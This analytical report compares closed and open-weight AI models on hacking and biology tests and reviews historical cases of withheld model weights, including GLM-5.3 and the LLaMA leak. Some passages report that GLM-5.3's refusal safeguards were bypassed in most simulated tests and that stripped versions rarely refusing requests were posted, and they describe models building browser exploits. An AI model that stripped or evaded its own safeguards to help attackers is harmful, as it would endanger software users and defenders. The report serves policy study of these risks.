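Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. In its own report two weeks earlier, CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 at 41 and Claude Mythos Preview at 57. By these scores, Kimi K3 appears to have been more than halfway to the best closed model. But it earned all its points in the earlier stages and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading closed models did so on 20 of them on average.

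On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help once given access. The simulation is easier than most real targets because nobody defends the network, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers built in a route to the end.

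Whether Kimi K3 had crossed a dangerous level therefore depends on the attacker. A model that succeeds one time in ten could help a criminal with many poorly protected companies to attack, but not a spy with a single well-guarded target.

The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. They ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

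They also switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to compare their capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. The evaluation group SaferAI ran into this difference when it tested GLM-5.2 against closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," said Henry Papadatos of SaferAI. A would-be attacker whom the safeguards stop has to wait for an open-weight model, even if a closed model with the same skill has been on sale for months.

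### After a jump at the frontier

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched came out earlier, between November 2025 and February 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April advances.

The lag can change when closed models improve suddenly. Suppose closed and open-weight models both gain one point a month on some test, and open-weight models are five points behind. The lag is five months. If a new closed model then gains six points overnight, the gap grows to 11 points, and open-weight models will take 11 months to match the new model at their old rate. They can match it in five months only if they make a similar jump. That might happen quickly if the advance came from a training method that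 other developers can work out, and slowly if it came from more computing power than they can afford.

By October, a version of Epoch AI's index that uses only cybersecurity tests provided some evidence on this. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. That is above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), so they estimate a lag of six to seven months. About half a year after the jump, open-weight models had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview, while the leading closed models had reached 171.

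Epoch's lag of six to seven months is not directly comparable with AISI's four to seven, because the two groups count differently. AISI measures the time between the two models' releases, while Epoch counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already some weeks old. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. If the weights came out on that schedule, GLM-5.3 passed GPT-5.4 five to six months after GPT-5.4's release, within AISI's range.

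The choice of test matters even more for GLM-5.3 than for earlier models, because Z.ai trained it specifically on cyber tasks. Axios reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests models on known flaws in real software, but trailed both on ExploitBench. A developer that focuses on one dangerous skill can catch up in that skill well before its model's general score would suggest. Mantell and Stewart also advise caution because some of the cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

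GLM-5.3 also scores two points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity, on Epoch's cyber index. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged the best released models to be well below that level. A year later, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Its score doesn't prove that it would meet OpenAI's definition of High, but it leaves little reason to think that withholding GPT-5.5's weights would still delay much.

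### Biological thresholds and test scores

AI companies do not agree on what level of biological capability is dangerous. OpenAI first rated a released model High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the companies' positions a year later. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 High. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 extra protections because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but judged that it did not reach the next level, which concerns experts and new weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, although Gemini 3 Pro had triggered an early warning. Without an agreed level, there can be no agreed date on which a closed model crossed it, and so no fixed point from which to measure the open-weight lag.

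There are, however, many test scores, most of them from tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks and employs Marshall and colleagues. Its Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus laboratories. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical problems with the pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods. In these three tests, a model must pick every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones. World-Class Biology requires written answers to questions that only a few specialists could answer.

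Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the broadest recent comparison of open-weight models on these tests. Reflection, an American company, released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026, and ran it and 12 others three times on each test. The table compares the best open-weight scores with those SecureBio measured for a pre-release version of the closed GPT-5.5 in April 2026. All figures are percentages.

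| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 21 | 56 (GLM-5.2) | 52 |
| Human pathogens | 31 | 61 (Beam) | 65 |
| Molecular biology | 33 | 59 (Kimi K3) | 56 |
| World-Class Biology | 14 | 48 (Kimi K3) | 53 |

The last two columns do not measure the gap, because the models took different versions of the tests. Reflection used only the virology questions without pictures, while GPT-5.5 answered the full set. Reflection's version of the pathogen test dates from July, after SecureBio had finished testing GPT-5.5. The scores therefore do not show that GLM-5.2 knows more virology than GPT-5.5.

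All 13 open-weight models beat the human expert score on the pathogen and molecular biology tests, even though the experts mostly answered questions in their own specialities. Closed models had passed experts in virology by the spring of 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of them. If the dangerous level were simply knowing more than a specialist about laboratory problems, open-weight models would already be past it.

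World-Class Biology comes closest to a fair comparison, since both groups used 96 written questions. Kimi K3 scored 48 per cent, the best of the 13 open-weight models but five points below GPT-5.5. SecureBio scored GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, at 56 per cent on the questions it did not refuse. By these numbers, Kimi K3 had still not matched a model seven months older. However, the two groups used different graders, and Reflection relied on a jury of three open-weight models, so the results only hint that the lag is longer for rare expertise than for standard laboratory knowledge.

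Knowing the answers also does not mean that someone can make anything. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 models and some without. The help made no statistically significant difference overall. However, so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect, and there were signs of progress on some individual steps.

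Reflection AI ran a smaller trial that tested only written plans. Twenty people without scientific training each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against a list of 14 requirements. Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero, even though both models are strong open-weight models. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person accounted for most of the difference. Nobody worked without a model, so the trial can't measure how much either model helped.

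### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss

All of these scores are for models as their developers published them, but someone with the weights can train a model further. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much difference that makes. Wallace and colleagues at the company simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

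They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI rated below High, and with the best open-weight models of the time. On four biology tests of their own, the further-trained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's four tests, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528. It trailed o3 on all the hacking tests, and neither model completed any simulated network without hints. Extra training on hacking challenges made little difference, because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools.

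OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers agreed that even the further-trained version of gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, so their study, if anything, overstated how much gpt-oss added.

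This study comes closest to measuring a lag in biology. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, so an open-weight model matched o3 on SecureBio's tests after about four months. But gpt-oss needed the extra training to do so, and it was still behind o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. Both models also came from OpenAI, so the four-month gap reflects when the company chose to release them and is weak evidence of how fast an independent developer could catch up.

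Wallace and colleagues also see a problem with judging each release against what is already available. If every new open-weight model is only slightly better than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, even if the releases together bring open-weight models past a dangerous level. They recommend looking at absolute capability as well. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" largely because comparable open-weight models already existed. That may well be right, but the next developer can cite Beam to make the same argument.

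### No measured lag for biology

No evaluator appears to have published a lag in months for biological capabilities. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and says its result can't be extended to others. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. In June 2026, SecureBio launched a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index. A lag could be calculated from it, but SecureBio did not include one in its announcement. In its report on SaferAI, The Next Web described GLM-5.2 as "only a few months behind" on hacking and biology tasks together, without giving a separate figure for biology.

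SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models ahead of open-weight ones "by around 4 months" and argues that strong safeguards on closed models therefore offer little practical security. It gives no biological measurement to support that figure, which matches the average lag Epoch AI found for general capability. The argument depends mainly on whether open-weight models already have enough knowledge to be dangerous, and SecureBio's own test scores are much better evidence of that than the four-month figure.

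The case for withholding weights depends on an estimate of the lag. Anyone who claims that keeping a model private gives biosecurity four months to prepare assumes that the lag in biology matches the general average, and the lag in cyber has not matched it closely. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter in cyber than overall, while Epoch's cyber lag in October was two to three months longer than its general average from the spring.

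The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than average. Open-weight developers could lengthen it by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though a mild version of this seems to have achieved little. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half the usual amount of biological data, and Wallace and colleagues found that it did no worse on biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The lag could also be short for textbook knowledge, where open and closed models both already do well, and long for the rare expertise in World-Class Biology.

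No published experiment shows when a closed model first gave novices hands-on help, so the lag for this capability cannot be measured. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit, and the companies' later High ratings are precautions based on tests and judgement.

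## Models held back on purpose and when equals appeared

Several times since 2019, a developer has announced a model but kept its weights private, and someone else has later published a model that could do much the same job. Each case is a rough natural experiment that provides a different kind of evidence from benchmarks. It shows how long it took to match one capability, who matched it and what they needed to do so. Some of the developers withheld their weights for safety, others to protect revenue or because they had not finished their paper.

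### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million weights, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It promised to release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and released two in May and August. Commey calls this staged release the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

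On August 20, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2, although several organisations could train one. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published one. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar academic model, and estimated the cloud computing cost at about $50,000. Their model came out six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and did about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on November 5, nearly nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

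An earlier attempt to match GPT-2 shows how easily judging by size alone can give the wrong date for an equal model. In June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a model of the same size as the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. When he tested the model, he found it was far weaker than GPT-2.

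### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began selling access the next month. OpenAI gave commercial reasons for withholding the weights, and added that it could respond to misuse more easily if it ran the model itself.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, traced how models similar to GPT-3 spread. An open model of the same size took about two years to appear. Meta announced its OPT models in May 2022 but gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers who asked for it. In July, an international group of volunteers called BigScience published BLOOM, which anyone could download. Cottier concluded that the cost of computing held others back most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to run training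 at that scale. Free software for large training runs, the publicity around GPT-3 and donated computing all helped. BigScience, for instance, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

Other companies could build such a model much earlier. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel announced models of about GPT-3's size in 2021. All three kept their weights private. So for most of the two years, the public was waiting for someone able to build such a model and willing to release its weights.

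On Meta's tests, OPT-175B came close to the original GPT-3, but OpenAI had already switched its customers in January 2022 to a version trained to follow instructions, which people found much easier to use. Someone who downloaded BLOOM that summer got roughly what OpenAI had been selling in 2020.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well as the weights. Its technical report left out the model's size, training data and computing used, citing both competition and safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training had cost more than $100 million. By Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was clearly stronger, followed in July, after 16 months. Counted from the end of GPT-4's training, about seven months before its release, the waits were 21 and 23 months.

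Other closed developers were also slow to match GPT-4. The first of their models that many people considered equal to it were Google's Gemini Ultra, released in February 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March. For about eleven months after GPT-4's release, no other company sold an equal, so no open developer could have shortened the wait by much by choosing to publish. The first open model at that level came out only about three months after Gemini Ultra.

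### Image generators and protein models

In April 2022 OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI let people in gradually from a waiting list and blocked requests for violent or sexual images. On August 22, four and a half months later, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with the company Runway and researchers in Munich. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, said the computing cost $600,000. Stable Diffusion could run on a good home graphics card, and users could switch off its safety filter. Five weeks later OpenAI dropped its waiting list.

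Stable Diffusion owed little to DALL-E 2. The Munich group had published Stable Diffusion's central method in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The method needs less computing because it works on a compressed version of each picture rather than on every pixel. Measuring the delay from OpenAI's restrictions therefore leaves out months of work that another team had already done.

Protein models were a more direct case of rebuilding. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. DeepMind gave only an outline of how it worked while it prepared a full paper. A group led by Minkyung Baek in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and posted its paper in June 2021. Epoch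 AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites the case as evidence that a small academic team can nearly reproduce a breakthrough within seven months on limited public information. DeepMind published its own code and weights on July 15, the day RoseTTAFold appeared in *Science*, so the rebuilt model had little time to serve as a substitute.

DeepMind was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, outsiders could use the model only through a website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. DeepMind said it had to balance scientific access against the interests of Isomorphic Labs, its sister company in drug discovery. Many scientists protested that the code was missing, but the paper included detailed pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the program, and several groups worked from it. In September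 the start-up Chai Discovery published Chai-1, a model of comparable accuracy. In November DeepMind released its code and offered the weights to academics on request, and within a week a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, free for any use. Outsiders therefore waited four months for Chai-1 and six for a model that drug companies could use without restriction.

These models predict molecular structures, and a non-specialist could do little harm with them alone. But the AlphaFold cases are evidence against assuming that biological models would be slower to copy than language models. The protein data was public, and academic groups needed far less computing than a large language model takes.

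### Claude Mythos Preview

Anyone willing to pay could eventually use GPT-3 or GPT-4. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to its partners in Project Glasswing. Outsiders therefore had to wait both for a comparable model on general sale and for one they could download.

OpenAI began selling a comparable model, GPT-5.5, the same month. O'Reilly's *Radar trends to watch May 2026* (2026) contrasts the two companies' decisions and notes that some people were calling GPT-5.5 "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". The two models are three points apart on Epoch AI's cyber index, but CAISI placed Mythos Preview well ahead on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks on Chrome. OpenAI could not have copied Mythos Preview within a few weeks, so it must have been developing GPT-5.5 in parallel. OpenAI's customers still had to work within its safeguards.

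Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". Some observers thought this had happened by June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. The next day, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as a sign that they no longer believe anyone can confine such capabilities to well-meaning users. But AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to models from February or earlier, which Mythos Preview had clearly surpassed.

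GLM-5.3 is a much better candidate for an equal to Mythos Preview. Z.ai published its weights on August 28, under five months after Anthropic's announcement and somewhat sooner than Stamos had forecast. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

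*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete attacks and Mythos Preview 56. Anthropic also drew 100 tasks at random from an internal test built on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that searches open-source programs for faults. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In a third trial, an expert spent a day with GLM-5.3, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

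Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so it has some interest in showing that an open model is dangerous. But it had no obvious interest in announcing that its head start was over, and outside measurements are broadly consistent with its account. Blanco reports that CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. Four months before the model's release was April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. But on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview in October. The evidence so far suggests that an open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks by the end of August, but that none had matched it across all cyber tasks as of October.

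During the interval, according to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers can still exploit those flaws until someone repairs the software and users install the update. Defenders outside the programme got less from the delay. Axios reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while investigating a break-in to its own systems, because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

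### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model, giving access only to selected security partners. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. According to the model's documentation, its abilities grew most in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

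A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

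AISI notes that screening and monitoring end once a model's weights are published, leaving only its refusal training. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique, but the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The simulation ran no code, so it tested whether the model would cooperate, not whether the attack would have worked. Blanco reports that within days of GLM-5.3's release, several developers had posted altered versions that seldom refused requests.

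The two weeks were more useful as a warning. Commey's condition for a useful private window is that the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. A security company might test for a few urgent flaws in two weeks, but a hospital group or the volunteers behind a widely used program would need much longer. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for free. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

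Of these cases, this one shows most clearly how much time restraint gains. No other open-weight model came close to GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench that August (Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent), so Z.ai's decision to hold it back delayed open access by fourteen days and lengthened Anthropic's head start by the same amount.

### Why some waits were longer

Computing cost explains much of the early pattern. GPT-2 cost $50,000 to rebuild and Stable Diffusion cost $600,000 to train, and in both cases the wait for an equal was about half a year or less. GPT-3, which cost millions, took two years to match. GPT-4 cost far more than GPT-3 but was matched sooner. By then ChatGPT had shown investors that language models could make money, and companies that could not have paid for a GPT-3 in 2020 were buying thousands of chips.

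GLM-5.3 is even harder to explain by cost alone. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In an analysis published the week Project Glasswing began, Epoch AI judged that firms at such a disadvantage probably could not compete fully at the frontier. Z.ai has not done so in general ability, but it nearly caught up in the one dangerous skill it had concentrated on.

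Secrecy about methods seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Groups rebuilding AlphaFold 3 had pseudocode and took four to six months, while Baek's team had only an outline of AlphaFold 2 and took about seven. An equal to GPT-4 took over a year to appear, and OpenAI had said almost nothing about how GPT-4 worked, but its cost explains the delay equally well. There are too few cases to separate the effects of secrecy and cost.

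Knowing that something is possible can be as useful as a description of it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know that the effort is worthwhile. AlphaFold 2 had that effect on structural biologists, and OpenAI's o1 had it on developers of reasoning models. A laboratory that withholds weights but announces what its model can do still gives others this knowledge. Anthropic could hardly have recruited software companies to Project Glasswing without telling them what Mythos Preview could do.

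Imitating a rival's model takes time. Epoch AI points out that firms such as Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on the final training run, and that even a company that understood a rival's innovation on the day of release would need a new run, which might take three months. When an equal model appears sooner, as GPT-5.5 did, its developer was already working on it before the rival's release.

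The number of capable rivals has grown since 2020, but the wait for an open-weight model ends only when one of them chooses to publish. DeepMind had a larger model than GPT-3 within seven months and held it back. Companies also change their minds about publishing. Meta's Llama 3.1 ended one of the waits for an open-weight equal to GPT-4, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed, at least at first, according to Epoch AI. If Z.ai had kept its model closed in August, Anthropic's head start might have lasted until another laboratory published, perhaps for months longer.

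### How far to trust the dates

People remember these cases partly because a public model later matched the withheld one. GPT-2, for example, became famous as the model that two graduates rebuilt. A withheld model that was never matched has no such date to count. Developers can also withhold a model without telling anyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for its first seven months. Leaving out these two kinds of cases probably makes withholding look less effective than it was. The famous cases therefore cannot give a fair average, and seven or eight would be too few for one anyway.

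The cases also lack a comparison, so nobody knows whether GPT-4-level models would have reached the public sooner if OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020.

Whether an open model equals a withheld one also depends on who is using it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, says in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that using a model on the scale of Mythos takes the weights, the software that gives the model tools, and the computing power to run it. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, while Stable Diffusion needed less than ten. Hobbyists could run Stable Diffusion, an open equal of DALL-E 2, on the day it came out, but most of them could not have run GLM-5.3 at home.

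For each model held back, the table gives an early and a late candidate for its equal, because reasonable people would pick different ones. Months are counted from when the developer announced the model it held back.

| Model held back | Announced | Early candidate | Months | Late candidate | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | Feb 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, Aug 2019 | 6 | OpenAI's own weights, Nov 2019 | 9 |
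| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B, for researchers, May 2022 | 23 | BLOOM, for anyone, July 2022 | 25 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Nov 2020 | RoseTTAFold paper, June 2021 | 6.5 | DeepMind's own weights, July 2021 | 7.5 |
| DALL-E 2 | Apr 2022 | Stable Diffusion, Aug 2022 | 4.5 | None agreed | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Chai-1, Sept 2024 | 4 | Boltz-1, Nov 2024 | 6 |
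| Claude Mythos Preview (cyber) | Apr 2026 | GLM-5.3, Aug 2026 | Under 5 | None by Oct 2026 on Epoch AI's cyber index | Over 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | Z.ai's own weights, Aug 2026 | 0.5 | – | – |

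## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and other leaks

Other developers trained and published models comparable to GPT-3 and GPT-4. Meta's LLaMA family of language models became public through a leak.

### From approved researchers to everyone

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it offered access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It said this was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Successful applicants downloaded the files to their own machines.

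On March 3, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*). Meta would not discuss where the copy came from. Joelle Pineau, who ran its AI research, said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

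Meta then tried to limit access to the weights, but the torrent stayed up. On March 6 it got Hugging Face to remove several copies. In a notice to the code-hosting site GitHub dated March 20, Meta (2023) claimed ownership of LLaMA and demanded the removal of llama-dl, a small program that downloaded the weights from another site. The next day GitHub removed the program along with other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all.

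### Laptops and chatbots

LLaMA could continue text, but Meta had not trained it to answer questions or follow instructions, and the larger versions needed expensive graphics processors. The Verge wrote that downloading it would do very little for the average internet user. Within four weeks, outsiders had made good progress on both the training and hardware problems.

On March 10 the developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This shrank the 7-billion-parameter version to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion version to just under 8, small enough for a good laptop. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes running both within a day. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own computer. That weekend somebody got the smallest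 version working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, although it took about ten seconds to produce each token.

Three days after llama.cpp was released, a team at Stanford made the smallest LLaMA follow instructions for less than $600 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). They paid OpenAI just under $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 sample instructions with answers, then trained LLaMA on them for three hours on eight rented processors, which is a form of distillation. In a blind comparison, the team's five student members preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This is weak evidence that the two models were equal, because the students were judging their own project, but it suggests that the difference was small on everyday requests such as writing emails. The team published its data and method, asked Meta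 for guidance on releasing the weights, and soon took its online demo down, citing hosting costs and poor content filters.

Vicuna followed on March 30 from LMSYS, a group with members at several universities. LMSYS trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, at a cost of about $300. *Vicuna* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, Vicuna's total score was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that the model struggled with basic mathematics and had limited coding ability.

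Both teams could probably have built their chatbots without the leak, because they worked at universities, whose researchers Meta had invited to apply for the weights. But the leak let more people use the results. LMSYS distributed Vicuna as a set of differences to add to the original LLaMA weights, so officially only people with an approved copy could rebuild it. After March 3, anyone could do so with a leaked copy.

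### LLaMA beside the closed models

LLaMA was well short of the frontier when it leaked. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, eleven days later. The table compares the largest LLaMA with GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 (the model family behind the first ChatGPT) and with Llama 2, which Meta published openly that July. The figures are percentages from Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), *LLaMA*, and Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), *Llama 2*, who took the GPT scores from OpenAI.

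| Test | LLaMA 65B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 63.4 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 68.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.9 | 57.1 | 92.0 | 56.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 23.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 29.9 |

DeepMind's closed model Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Eleven months later, LLaMA 65B scored four points lower, though it beat Chinchilla on all but one of the reported common-sense reasoning tests. A fair estimate of the lag is about a year, and longer for programming.

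Among models that anyone could download, though, LLaMA was the strongest, as CyberScoop noted in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Its small size mattered as much as its scores. BLOOM had been public since July 2022, but it had about 176 billion weights and needed a server full of processors. LLaMA 13B beat the original GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many weights. The leak therefore gave the public little beyond what OpenAI's paying customers already had, but it let people run something like GPT-3 at home, where nobody could monitor or block what they did with it.

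### How much sooner the public got it

The leak's effect depends on how long the public would have waited for another open model as good as LLaMA if the approved researchers had not shared their copies. The first serious candidates were Falcon 40B, which a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi published in late May 2023, and MPT 30B, which the American company MosaicML published in June. Touvron, Martin and colleagues ran the same tests on them as on the LLaMA models. The programming column is an average of two tests.

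| Model | Public from | MMLU | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | March 3 (leak) | 46.9 | 18.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | March 3 (leak) | 57.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | March 3 (leak) | 63.4 | 30.7 |
| Falcon 40B | Late May | 55.4 | 15.2 |
| MPT 30B | June | 46.9 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | July 18 | 54.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 18 | 68.9 | 37.5 |

Someone who wanted LLaMA 13B's general knowledge and had a large enough computer could have used Falcon 40B just under three months after the leak. A programmer would have done better to wait for MPT 30B. People with only a laptop needed a small model, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Falcon and MPT both scored well below LLaMA 7B on MMLU. Berkeley researchers rebuilt the smaller LLaMA models from Meta's published description and public data, and released them as OpenLLaMA in stages up to mid-June. Like Falcon and MPT, OpenLLaMA didn't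 depend on the leak. Nothing matched LLaMA 65B until Llama 2, four and a half months after the leak.

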